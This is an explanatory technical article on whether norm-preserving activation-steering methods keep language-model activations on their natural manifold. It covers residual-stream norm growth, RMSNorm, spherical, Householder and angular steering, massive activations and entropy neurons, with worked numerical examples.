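# Whether norm-preserving interventions keep language models on their natural activation manifold

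## What are activations, their norms and the activation manifold?

An activation is the vector of numbers that a language model computes for one token (a word or a piece of a word) at one of its layers. Researchers can record activations while a model runs, or change them before the next layer uses them. A deliberate change is called an intervention. Steering is an intervention meant to push the model's behaviour towards a chosen concept, such as truthfulness or a cheerful tone. Researchers also use interventions to find out what a given activation does.

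Most interventions somewhat change the activation vector's length, or norm. Since about 2024, several groups have proposed methods that hold the norm fixed, on the view that this keeps the model in states it would reach without intervention. Judging that view requires knowing what determines the norm and which parts of the model respond to it.

### The residual stream and the norm

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two blocks each. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP block (a small conventional neural network) processes each token separately. Each block computes a new vector and adds it to the activation it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs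 of all previous layers. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but keeps whatever one layer adds available to every later layer unless some layer removes it. Each token's residual stream vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

The norm of an activation h with entries h₁ to h_d is its ordinary Euclidean length:

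‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

Dividing h by its norm gives a vector of length one, the activation's direction. Since the blocks keep adding to the stream, its norm changes from layer to layer, and mostly it grows. A normalisation layer therefore stands in front of each block and rescales the vector to a standard size. One layer of the model then amounts to two updates, which Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write in essentially this form:

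h′ = h + Attn(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

The attention block also takes in the normalised activations of earlier tokens, which the shorthand leaves out.

The Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 model families, on which much of the steering research runs, use a normalisation layer called RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction:

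RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here g is a list of learned gains, one for each entry, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. RMS(h) is the norm divided by √d. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a norm of 5 and an RMS of about 3.54. With gains of 1, the output is about (0.85, 1.13), which has length √2. The activation (6, 8) is twice as long and gives the same output. When all the gains are 1, every output lies on a sphere of radius √d. Learned gains stretch that sphere into an ellipsoid, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that this ellipsoid depends only on the gains.

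So a block receives the same input from two activations that point the same way, even if their lengths differ. The norm still matters because the block's output is added to the unnormalised h, and the longer h is, the harder it is for later blocks to change its direction. For example, if a block adds a vector of length 10 at a right angle to the activation, it turns an activation of length 100 by about 6 degrees and one of length 200 by about 3.

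### Adding a vector, or swapping one in

Additive steering is the plain method against which researchers compare the others. It replaces h with

h + αv

where v is a fixed vector that stands for the concept and α is a strength coefficient. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), v comes from a single pair of prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracts the second activation from the first at the same layer, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it while the model processes some other text. A model that had continued "I hate you because" with an insult now produced "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The change had a price. On a set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101, while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts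 ordinary text, rose from 16.0 to 20.4 for the steered output. On a second set, from the internet forum /pol/, toxicity fell only from 0.323 to 0.305 and perplexity went from 19.3 to 48.0.

A concept direction computed from a single pair of prompts also reflects any other differences between them. To reduce this problem, researchers usually average the activations over many examples with the concept and many without it, then take the difference of the two means, v = μ₊ − μ₋. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) uses 256 pairs of contrasting completions for each concept and scales the difference to length one. It also defines a concept score, the cosine of the angle between an activation and the concept direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

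The concept score depends on the activation's length as well as the coefficient α. Adding a vector of length 50 to a perpendicular activation raises the score from 0 to 0.45 if the activation has length 100, but only to 0.24 if it has length 200.

Activation patching, the other basic intervention, is usually used for diagnosis. The experimenter runs the model on one input, saves an activation, and writes it over the corresponding activation in a run on another input. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses calendar questions such as "Two days from Monday is". If replacing the day token's activation with the one from the same sentence about Thursday changes the answer from Wednesday to Saturday, then that activation carries information about the day. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes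 two directions of copying. Denoising puts activations from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one to find which of them restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse to find what breaks it. The two can give different results. If a model has a backup route to the answer, corrupting the main route may break nothing, even though restoring it would have been enough to recover the answer.

Patching a whole vector inserts an activation that the model itself produced, though for different text. Patching only part of a vector, such as its component along a few chosen directions, is riskier because the resulting mixture may not occur for any input.

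### The activation manifold

A residual-stream vector could take any value in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think the vectors a model produces on ordinary text occupy only a small part of that space, a region of much lower dimension that is probably curved. They call this region the activation manifold and describe activations outside it as off-manifold.

The standard example is the days of the week. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open language models, represent the seven days around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The natural path from Monday to Thursday follows the circle past Tuesday and Wednesday. Additive steering instead moves in a straight line through the circle's interior, where none of the days lie. This is why people worry about straight lines, though experiments are needed to show how each path affects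 a model's answers.

It is less clear how literally to take the word "manifold". In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) formally assume that each layer has a low-dimensional set M such that, for inputs the model handles stably, the activation lies within a distance ε of M with probability at least 1 − δ. They add that the rest of the network decodes an activation less reliably the further it lies from M. They don't specify a shape for M, and a large enough ε would make the first statement true of almost any data. That statement is informative only once someone specifies what M is and how to measure distance from it.

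Each study does that in its own way. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) fits a curve. It takes activations from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, reduces them to 64 dimensions, averages those that share an answer (such as all the questions whose answer is Wednesday), and draws a cubic spline, a smooth curve, through the averages. Another option is a Gaussian distribution, which describes natural activations by their mean and by how much they spread in each direction. A third is a generative model, a second network trained to produce vectors that resemble recorded activations. Vectors that this network readily produces count as natural. The roughest approximation is a sphere. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses one on the grounds that norms at a given layer cluster tightly,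 and restores the original norm after each intervention.

That sphere is centred on the zero vector, whereas the weekday circle is centred on the average of the seven days' activations, which lies elsewhere in the space. Rotating an activation about the origin therefore does not generally move it from one day to the next.

Even the weekday circle may not be a continuous manifold. A curve fitted through the seven weekday averages includes points between Monday and Tuesday whether or not any natural activations lie there. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for natural activations in those gaps and found seven separate clusters instead. "Manifold" is best read as a working hypothesis, and the reliability of a claim that some method stays on the manifold depends on how the manifold was constructed.

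### Measuring closeness to natural activations

Four measures recur in this literature.

- The Mahalanobis distance of an activation h is its distance from the mean μ of natural activations, in units of their spread in each direction: √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)), where Σ is their covariance matrix.
- The Earth Mover's Distance between two sets of activations is the least work, amount moved times distance moved, that would reshape one distribution into the other.
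- The Fréchet distance, as machine-learning researchers use the term, compares two sets after fitting a Gaussian to each; its square is ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).
- The distance to a fitted curve is the length of the shortest straight line from the activation to any point on the curve.

Mahalanobis distance and distance to the fitted curve can disagree about how close a vector is to the manifold. A Gaussian fitted to the seven weekdays has its mean at the centre of their circle. The centre therefore has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the best possible score, even though no weekday lies there and the fitted curve is a full radius away.

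The Earth Mover's and Fréchet distances have a different limitation. They compare whole sets of activations, so they don't measure whether each activation suits its own text. Shuffling natural activations at random among a thousand prompts would leave the set unchanged and both distances at zero, but the model's answers would presumably be nonsense. A low score on either measure therefore means only that the steered activations look like natural ones in aggregate.

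### The case for fixing the norm

The argument for norm-preserving interventions begins with a line of algebra. If v has length one, then

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(v·h) + α²

where v·h is the dot product, positive when the activation already leans towards the concept. For an activation of length 100 at a right angle to v, a coefficient of 50 raises the norm to 112 and a coefficient of 100 raises it to 141. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, point out that the distortion varies with the alignment between h and v as well as with α, so the experimenter does not control it.

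In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen (2024) observed that activations within one layer have roughly the same norm. They concluded that additive steering with a large coefficient breaks this regularity and in extreme cases turns the output into gibberish, while a coefficient small enough to preserve it may not change the behaviour. They instead treat meaning as a matter of direction and turn the activation towards the concept without increasing its norm. Vu and Nguyen add that growing norms force the experimenter to tune α separately for each layer, and they read RMSNorm as evidence that models represent concepts by direction. A heading on their conference poster reads "Interventions should be norm-preserving". You et al. hope that rotation will allow control "without shattering the manifold required for coherent generation".

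The algebra is correct, and very large additions do ruin a model's output, but adding αv to an activation h does not always increase its norm. When h points away from the concept, v·h is negative. Any α between 0 and −2(v·h) then shortens the vector, and α = −2(v·h) leaves its length unchanged. Aparin and Gaintseva found that whether natural activations have nearly equal norms depends on the model's architecture.

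RMSNorm also supports the argument less than its advocates suggest. Vu and Nguyen note that normalisation makes any earlier change effectively norm-preserving, so the next block gets the same input whether the experimenter only adds αv or also rescales the result to its original norm. An inflated norm can do harm only in the residual stream, by making later blocks' additions smaller relative to the whole. That may matter a good deal, but it is a narrower worry than an unnatural vector passing directly into the next block.

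### Natural, faithful and predictable

People who favour norm-preserving methods tend to want several things from them, and the word "manifold" makes these easy to confuse. Asking three separate questions about any intervention is safer.

An activation is natural if ordinary input could have produced it or something close to it. The four distances above are attempts to test this. Wurgaft and colleagues also apply the word to behaviour, calling an output natural when it resembles what the model produces without intervention. An unnatural activation might still lead to a natural output.

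An intervention's effect is faithful if it works through the mechanism the model itself uses for that behaviour. An intervention might instead activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations. The behaviour could then change as the experimenter hoped, leading them to credit the wrong mechanism. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence of a related problem: some ways of corrupting a prompt push the model outside its normal range of behaviour, which could make conclusions about its inner workings unreliable.

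An intervention's effect is predictable if it changes in a regular way with the intervention's strength and from one input to the next. Additive steering is more predictable than its critics might expect. Xu and colleagues varied its strength on two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured the log-odds that the model preferred an answer with the target concept to a matched answer without it. These log-odds typically rose linearly at small strengths, then curved and levelled off. The model's ability to give a coherent answer of either kind was highest near zero strength and declined as the strength moved away from zero in either direction.

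A steering effect could be predictable but unfaithful, for example if a hidden pathway responds smoothly to α. A natural activation doesn't guarantee a faithful effect either. You et al. show a model under additive steering for truthfulness that answers a question about risk-free investments with "I have no comment". Models and people often give that reply, so the activation behind it may be ordinary. The reply avoids a falsehood, but probably not through the process the model uses when it knows the answer and gives it.

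## How do activation norms vary in a model that nobody has touched?

In an untouched model, activation norms vary with the layer, the token and the arrangement of the normalisation layers. The best-known pattern is growth with depth, which Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner documented in 2023. They ran dozens of short texts, most of which GPT-4 had written to resemble training data, through GPT-2 XL, an open model with 48 layers. At every layer they recorded the norm of each token's activation, excluding the first position because it behaves differently. The norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41.

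In most of the other open models tested, from the GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, the norm also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. In the smallest GPT-2, the standard deviation of an activation's entries, which is proportional to its norm in that model, rose from about 2 to nearly 16 over 12 layers, or roughly 20% per layer. In some of the GPT-Neo and Pythia models, however, the norm fell in the later layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes norms as often growing by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers.

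Growth of 4.5% per layer compounds to a factor of 1.045⁴⁸, or about 8.3, over 48 layers, so an activation that starts with length 100 would end with length 830. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 50 would raise the activation's concept score from 0 to 0.45 at the first layer, but only from 0 to 0.06 at the last.

### Why the norm grows

Some of the growth in norm comes from addition alone. If each block adds a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, the squared lengths add up, so after L additions the norm is √L times the length of a single added vector. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that to overwrite what is already in the stream, a block has to add a vector about as long as the stream itself, which makes overwriting harder for later blocks.

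Square-root growth slows with depth. The sixth addition lengthens the stream by about 10% and the forty-first by about 1%. For the stream to grow by a steady 4.5% per layer, the additions must get longer and longer. An addition perpendicular to the stream has to be 30% as long as the stream to produce that growth, while a parallel one has to be only 4.5% as long. Heimersheim and Turner found that the additions in GPT-2 XL were much too short for the perpendicular case and longer than the parallel case requires, so they must point partly along the stream.

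They considered two reasons why the additions get longer. Later layers might have larger weights, or activations might have some property that survives normalisation, such as the number of concepts they represent at once, and that leads blocks to produce longer outputs. To tell these apart, they examined the layers independently of their usual activations. The weight matrices that determine what an attention head adds grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention block's real outputs. When they fed the MLP blocks random vectors of a standard size, the outputs also grew at the expected rate between layers 30 and 43.

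Both results suggest that larger weights are the explanation, but not conclusively. Random inputs produced outputs with much larger norms than real activations do, about five times larger for attention. No single MLP weight matrix grew at the expected rate, and part of the growth came from a rising share of active neurons.

Their favoured explanation for why a model would learn such weights is that overshadowing an old feature is easier than cancelling it. To cancel a vector v, a later block has to add −v at the right length. But the block receives only the normalised activation, and v's length in the stream can't be determined from that. Making every new feature 4.5% larger than the last avoids the problem, because old features then shrink relative to new ones without having to be cancelled.

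This is plausible, but weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, should discourage it. Developers often exempt the gains in normalisation layers from the penalty, though. A second difficulty is that norms fall in the later layers of some models, which suggests that cancelling is possible, perhaps because a block can learn to predict the length of its input.

Measurements during training are firmer evidence that the growth is learned. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked the variance of activations in models that normalise only each block's input. Variance grew linearly with depth before training and exponentially after training on a few billion tokens. This fits Heimersheim and Turner's evidence on the weights, but it doesn't show that overshadowing causes the growth.

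### Choosing a steering strength

Because norms depend on depth, a coefficient of 50 means little until one knows the layer. Several papers from 2026 therefore set the strength relative to the norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

h_steered = h + α‖h‖v

where v has length one, and tries values of α from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation at every layer and in every model. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also uses a fraction of the norm, mainly to compare models of different sizes, since norms tend to be larger in larger models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps an ordinary coefficient but reports next to it the ratio between the added vector's length and the typical norm at that layer.

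Adapting the strength to each activation's norm removes the effect of depth, but the final norm and concept score still vary between tokens because they depend on the activation's initial alignment with the concept. With α = 0.5, an activation that starts with a concept score of 0.5 ends at 0.76, and its norm rises by 32%. One that starts at −0.5 ends at 0, and its norm falls by 13%.

The activation norm may also be a poor guide to how strongly to steer. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a vision-language model along emotion directions, each computed as the difference between mean activations on emotional and neutral inputs. At layers 22 to 24, the activations had average norms of 244 to 391, but these differences had norms of only 33 to 59. A vector as long as a whole activation would have been about seven times as long as the difference, and the paper predicts that adding it would have produced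 degenerate text. It instead measures steering strength in multiples of the difference's norm.

One such unit is about 0.14 in the formula above, so in one sense this is only a choice of units. But someone who wants to stay close to natural activations needs both lengths, because the activation's norm determines how far a given vector turns it, and the difference between the averages shows how far apart inputs with and without the concept normally lie.

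### What a change of norm does

Suppose an experimenter multiplies an activation by a positive number β and changes nothing else. In a model that normalises before each block, the next block reads the same input as before and therefore adds the same vector b. The new activation is

βh + b = β(h + b/β)

The block after that also normalises its input, so the β outside the brackets has no effect on it. The β inside the brackets acts as if b were β times shorter, for that block and every later one. The same applies to everything that later blocks add, so doubling an activation's norm halves the weight of these additions relative to the activation. A very large β would leave the activation's direction almost unchanged for the rest of the model, while a very small one would let the next blocks overwrite it.

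The change also affects attention with a delay. Later tokens attend to the activation through the same kind of normalisation layer, so at the next attention block they receive exactly what they would have without the change. They are affected only after the altered b/β has changed the activation's direction.

Changing the activation's norm after the last block does not affect the model's output, because the activation still goes through a final normalisation layer. *GeoNorm* (2026) shows that dividing the activation by any positive number before this layer leaves the result the same.

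Even without intervention, a block has a weaker effect on tokens with long activations. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a block can adjust the length of its output to the average norm at its layer but not to each token's norm, because normalisation removes that information. The block therefore turns unusually long activations too little and short ones too much.

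They also argue that growth with depth weakens later layers, since weight decay limits the large weights those layers would need to keep up. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found something like this in Llama 3.1 70B. The layers' additions shrank sharply relative to the stream around the middle of the model and stayed small until the last few layers. This counts somewhat against overshadowing as a general explanation, because most later layers in that model do not overshadow much. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the dilution as a design flaw. In its model, each layer takes a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum, and the outputs became more even in size across depth.

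#### Models that also normalise each block's output

The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* notes, normalise what a block adds as well as what it reads:

h′ = h + Norm_out(f(Norm_in(h)))

When a model normalises both the input and the output of each attention or MLP block, each block's addition raises the variance by a roughly constant amount. Variance therefore grows about linearly with depth, and the norm grows about with the square root of depth. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters with each normalisation arrangement and found much more moderate growth with this one.

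Multiplying h by β still leaves the block's addition unchanged, so the addition is smaller relative to the stream. Steering that also changes the direction of h can affect the two models differently. In Llama, the new direction might make a block produce a longer output, which would partly offset the longer stream. In Gemma, the output normalisation would bring that output back to nearly its usual size. An inflated norm should therefore weaken the effect of later blocks more consistently in Gemma, although this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

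The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 52-layer open model from the company Reflection that normalises inputs and outputs, and also divides the residual stream by the square root of the number of additions so far. If the additions are perpendicular and equally long, the norm stays the same from the first block to the last.

RMSNorm cancels the division, so the normalized input to each block doesn't change. An otherwise identical model without the division would compute the same outputs, but its activations would be about ten times longer after its 104 blocks. The absolute norm therefore depends partly on a scaling choice that doesn't affect the outputs. The computation depends on how long an activation is relative to the vectors that later blocks add to it.

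### First tokens and massive activations

The first token is the clearest exception to any typical norm. Heimersheim and Turner left it out because its norm rose steeply in the early layers of GPT-2 XL, levelled off far above the others and then fell near the end. Later researchers have traced this to massive activations, single entries of an activation vector with extremely large values. Sun and colleagues (2024) define an entry as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size at that layer. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) say such entries appear in every model examined so far, mostly at one token position and with nearly the same values whatever the text. Smaller models have the same pattern at lower values.

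Massive activations occur together with attention sinks. An attention head's weights over the available tokens must sum to one, even when none of those tokens is relevant. In that case, the attention usually goes to a token with little content. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that a few blocks near the beginning of the model add the extreme values that produce the extra length, and a few near the end add their opposites, which returns the activation to an ordinary size. In this case, then, models do cancel an old feature. Heimersheim and Turner had suggested that cancellation is easier at the first position because the activation there is predictable. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that after the layer where the amplification happens, the first token's activation points in nearly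 the same direction for every input.

The scaling argument explains why that direction could then persist. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measured a single entry of 17,536 at the first token, in layer 8 of an ordinary model. The whole activation must be at least that long, so adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 would turn it by only 0.03 degrees. In a version of the model with gated attention, where a learned multiplier can shrink what the attention block adds, the largest entry was 378.

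Such values do little harm when a model processes text, because the next block normalises them away. They matter more during training, because the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, shrinks in proportion to 1/RMS(h) as it passes back through a normalisation layer. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so their gradients accumulate there, and an activation with a large norm damps them. McClendon and colleagues tested this relation by switching off large entries one at a time. The gradient's size multiplied by the activation's RMS stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, so the damping depends on the activation's overall norm, not on any single entry.

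They also found that the size of massive activations depends on training choices. Peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight-decay coefficient, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. In three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed, the three largest entries were in entirely different places. These norms are natural in that the model produces them without intervention, but another training run on the same data could produce different ones.

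The first token's large norm complicates steering. If an experimenter sets the strength to half of each activation's norm, a first-token activation of length 17,536 receives a vector of length 8,768. That could disturb the sink for every later token, whereas a fixed vector of length 50 would hardly move the activation. The first token can also distort an average. If 99 tokens have norms of 100 and the first has a norm of 10,000, the mean is 199, so a vector meant to be half the typical norm would be about as long as an ordinary activation.

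*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges a related mismatch in its method, which computes the steering direction from the last real token of each prompt but the layer's mean norm from all positions, including padding tokens. Two papers that both report a strength of "half the layer's norm" may therefore have used quite different vectors.

### Neurons that act through the final norm

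A model can also use the final normalisation layer to adjust how confident its predictions are. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), Stolfo and colleagues found in 2024 that certain neurons in the last MLP block do this. They are called entropy neurons, after the measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. After the final normalisation, the model multiplies the activation by an unembedding matrix to get a score for each possible next token. Entropy neurons add a vector in directions that this matrix maps close to zero.

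Such a vector lowers the model's confidence indirectly. It makes the activation longer, so the normalisation layer divides everything by a larger number. Suppose the activation has length 100 and the neurons add a perpendicular vector of length 75. The new length is 125, and every token's score shrinks to 80% of what it was. If the two leading tokens had scores of 4 and 2, they now have 3.2 and 1.6. The ranking stays the same, but considering only those two tokens, the first one's probability falls from 88% to 83%.

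*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this in GPT-2 Medium by switching off the three strongest of these neurons. Entropy fell by over 3%, while the loss, which measures prediction error, changed by only 0.1%. The neurons had evidently been lowering the model's confidence with little effect on which tokens it favoured. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, so these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) suggests that entropy neurons may also help regulate when a model copies from its context.

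The model's confidence doesn't depend on the final norm itself. If the experimenter shortened the activation from 125 back to 100 after the neurons had acted, the normalisation layer would give exactly the same output and the scores would still be at 80%. Confidence falls when a larger share of the activation lies in directions the unembedding matrix ignores. A steering vector that points partly in those directions could flatten the model's predictions in the same way, whether or not the intervention restores the norm.

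### What a natural norm can mean

Each combination of model, layer and kind of token has its own distribution of activation norms, and a norm is natural only relative to that distribution. In the model that *FearCaut-Qwen* steers, a norm that is ordinary at one layer could be unusual two layers away. Architecture affects the spread of norms as well as their average. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms at a given layer vary much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen.

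By this standard, norm-preserving interventions have an advantage over additive steering. They keep the norm that the model produced for a given token at a given layer, so the norm is guaranteed to be natural, even for a first token with a massive activation. Additive steering doesn't guarantee this, though a modest change in norm may still fall well within the normal spread.

A stricter standard would consider norm and direction together. An activation with a norm of 17,536 is ordinary for a first token, but only in the one direction that first tokens take. If an experimenter rotated it towards an ordinary word's direction without changing its norm, the norm would still be right for its position, but the model would probably never produce such an activation.

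## Does fixing the norm keep an activation on the manifold?

Fixing the norm keeps an activation on a sphere around the origin, but natural activations occupy only a small part of that sphere. The main methods all keep the norm exactly, but they differ in where they turn the activation and how far, which determines whether it lands in or near that part.

They are easiest to compare after splitting the activation into two parts. Let v be the concept direction, with length one, and let c be the concept score. Then

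h = ‖h‖ (c v + √(1 − c²) u)

where u is a vector of length one at a right angle to v. The term with u is the activation's remaining content, which covers everything else it represents, such as the topic and the grammar of the sentence. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to ‖h‖².

### Ways of holding the norm fixed

The simplest method adds the concept vector as usual and then rescales the result:

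h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

Dividing by the new norm and multiplying by ‖h‖ restores the original length and keeps the direction that plain addition gives. As with plain addition, the same α produces different concept scores for different tokens.

Spherical Steering, the method of You and colleagues, moves the activation along the surface of the sphere towards v by the shortest route. If θ is the angle between the activation and v, and t is the share of that angle to cover, then

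h′ = ‖h‖ [ sin((1 − t)θ)/sin θ · h/‖h‖ + sin(tθ)/sin θ · v ]

The expression in square brackets is a point on an arc of radius one, so its length is one for every t. For example, if the activation starts at a right angle to v and t is 0.5, both weights are 0.71 and the activation ends up 45 degrees from v. At t = 1 the result is ‖h‖v, whatever the activation's original direction. Every token's activation would then keep its natural norm, but its direction would carry only the concept and no information about the text.

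You et al. limit this risk with a gate that sets t for each token. In a simplified but equivalent form, the gate computes δ = tanh(−κc), which is positive when the activation leans away from the concept. If δ is below a threshold β, the gate does not change the activation. Above the threshold, t rises in proportion to δ − β, up to a maximum the experimenter chooses. The constant κ controls how sharply the gate responds.

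Aparin and Gaintseva study a variant without a gate that gives every token the same final concept score γ:

h′ = ‖h‖ (γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

They point out that if α is chosen separately for each token so that addition reaches the score γ, then rescaling the result gives exactly this vector. Rescaled addition and movement along the sphere therefore differ only in how strongly they steer each token.

Pham and Nguyen start from a reflection instead. They train a linear probe, a classifier that draws a flat boundary through the origin between two kinds of activation, such as those for true and false answers. If w is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, the Householder matrix

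H = I − 2wwᵀ / (wᵀw)

flips the sign of the activation's component along w and leaves the rest as it was. A square doesn't depend on sign, so the norm stays the same. This is also additive steering with v = w/‖w‖ and α = −2(v·h), the coefficient that leaves the norm unchanged.

A reflection can't do much for an activation close to the boundary, since a score of −0.05 only becomes 0.05. Pham and Nguyen therefore train a small network to predict the angle φ by which to turn the activation. If ω is the angle between h and its mirror image Hh, the final activation is

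h′ = sin(φ)/sin(ω) · Hh + sin(ω − φ)/sin(ω) · h

This is the arc formula with the mirror image in place of v, and the predicted angle can go past the mirror image. Reflection kept the norm with or without the predicted angle, but on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, reflection alone left Llama 2 at 30% accuracy, about where it had started, while reflection with the predicted angle reached 52%.

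#### Rotation in a fixed plane

Angular Steering, from Vu and Nguyen, uses the same plane for every activation. Its first axis, b₁, is the concept direction. To find a second axis, they compute candidate concept directions throughout the model, take the axis along which these candidates vary most, and make it perpendicular to b₁. Rotation by an angle φ then changes the activation's two coordinates in the plane, p and q, and leaves everything outside the plane alone:

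(p, q) → (p cos φ − q sin φ, p sin φ + q cos φ)

In practice, Vu and Nguyen usually want each activation to end at a particular angle θ in the plane, wherever it started. If P(h) is the part of h that lies in the plane, their formula for this is

h′ = h − P(h) + ‖P(h)‖ (b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, state as a proposition that this practical formula does not preserve the norm, and they blame it for breakdowns in small models. In their proof, they set θ to zero, show that the formula still changes most activations, and conclude that the norms must change too. That last step is wrong. For example, if the first two coordinates are in the plane, the formula at θ = 0 turns the activation (3, 4, 12) into (5, 0, 12), and both vectors have a norm of 13.

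The norm stays the same for any activation, because the part outside the plane doesn't change and the part inside keeps its length. In this formula, an angle of zero specifies a target direction, so the vector is supposed to change. The norm would change only if b₁ and b₂ were not perpendicular unit vectors, or because of rounding errors.

Dang and Ngo propose rotating by a fixed offset instead, and only at layers where the two kinds of example fall on opposite sides of zero along the concept direction. They report that perplexity then stayed below their threshold at every angle in all eight models, while the original method often pushed it above the threshold in the smaller ones. Since both methods keep the norm fixed, the norm can't explain the difference. The choice of layers might explain it. So might the use of an offset, which preserves the differences between tokens within the plane,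 while a common target angle erases them.

The example also shows that using a fixed plane limits the concept score. The activation has length 13, but its projection onto the plane has length 5, so rotation in the plane cannot raise the score above 5/13, or about 0.38. Unrestricted movement along the sphere could raise it to 1.

Vu and Nguyen rotate the vector after each normalisation layer, just before it enters a block, which causes a less obvious problem. With learned gains, the possible outputs of RMSNorm form an ellipsoid, so their length depends on their direction. In two dimensions with gains of 2 and 1, an output along the first axis has length 2.83 and one along the second has length 1.41. Rotating the first output by a quarter turn preserves its length and produces (0, 2.83), which is twice as long as anything the layer can output in that direction. No input could have produced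 this vector, so keeping the norm guarantees an unnatural result here. The mismatch should be smaller when only a little of the vector lies in the plane of rotation.

### What happens to the remaining content

If the norm is fixed, the concept component can grow only if another component shrinks. In the example (3, 4, 12), the concept component rises from 3 to 5 and the component along b₂ falls from 4 to 0. Rescaled addition and movement along the sphere instead shrink all the other components by the same factor.

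An activation with a norm of 10 and a concept score of 0.1 has a concept component of length 1 and remaining content of length 9.95. Adding 8 units of the concept vector raises the concept component to 9 and leaves the remaining content at 9.95. The norm becomes 13.4 and the concept score 0.67. Rescaling to a norm of 10 leaves the score unchanged but multiplies both parts by 0.745. The concept component falls to 6.71, and the remaining content falls to 7.42, about a quarter below its original length.

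The general rule follows from the fact that addition never touches the remaining content. Before addition, its length is ‖h‖√(1 − c²). Afterwards, it must equal ‖h′‖√(1 − γ²), where γ is the new concept score. Setting the two equal gives

‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²)

In the example, this ratio is 0.995/0.742, or 1.34. The norm falls if the new score is closer to zero than the old one, and stays the same under reflection, where γ = −c. A method that keeps the norm multiplies the remaining content by the inverse of this ratio. The table shows what each approach does to the same starting activation at several target scores.

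| Target concept score | Length of vector added | Norm after plain addition | Remaining content if the norm stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.7 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 19.5 | 22.8 | 4.4 |

At a given target score, plain addition and rescaling give the next block the same input. Rescaling preserves the activation's norm, but it makes the remaining content too small relative to the vectors that later blocks add, by a quarter in the worked example, so those blocks can overwrite it more easily. Plain addition keeps that content at its usual relative size but changes the norm.

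An ordinary activation with a norm of 10 and a concept score of 0.67 would also have remaining content of length 7.42. The fixed-norm method would get the lengths of both parts right if ordinary text produced such activations, but scores that high may never occur in ordinary text. In the vision-language model discussed earlier, emotional and neutral inputs differed on average by about 0.14 of the activation's norm, and raising the concept score from 0.1 to 0.67 is a change about four times as large.

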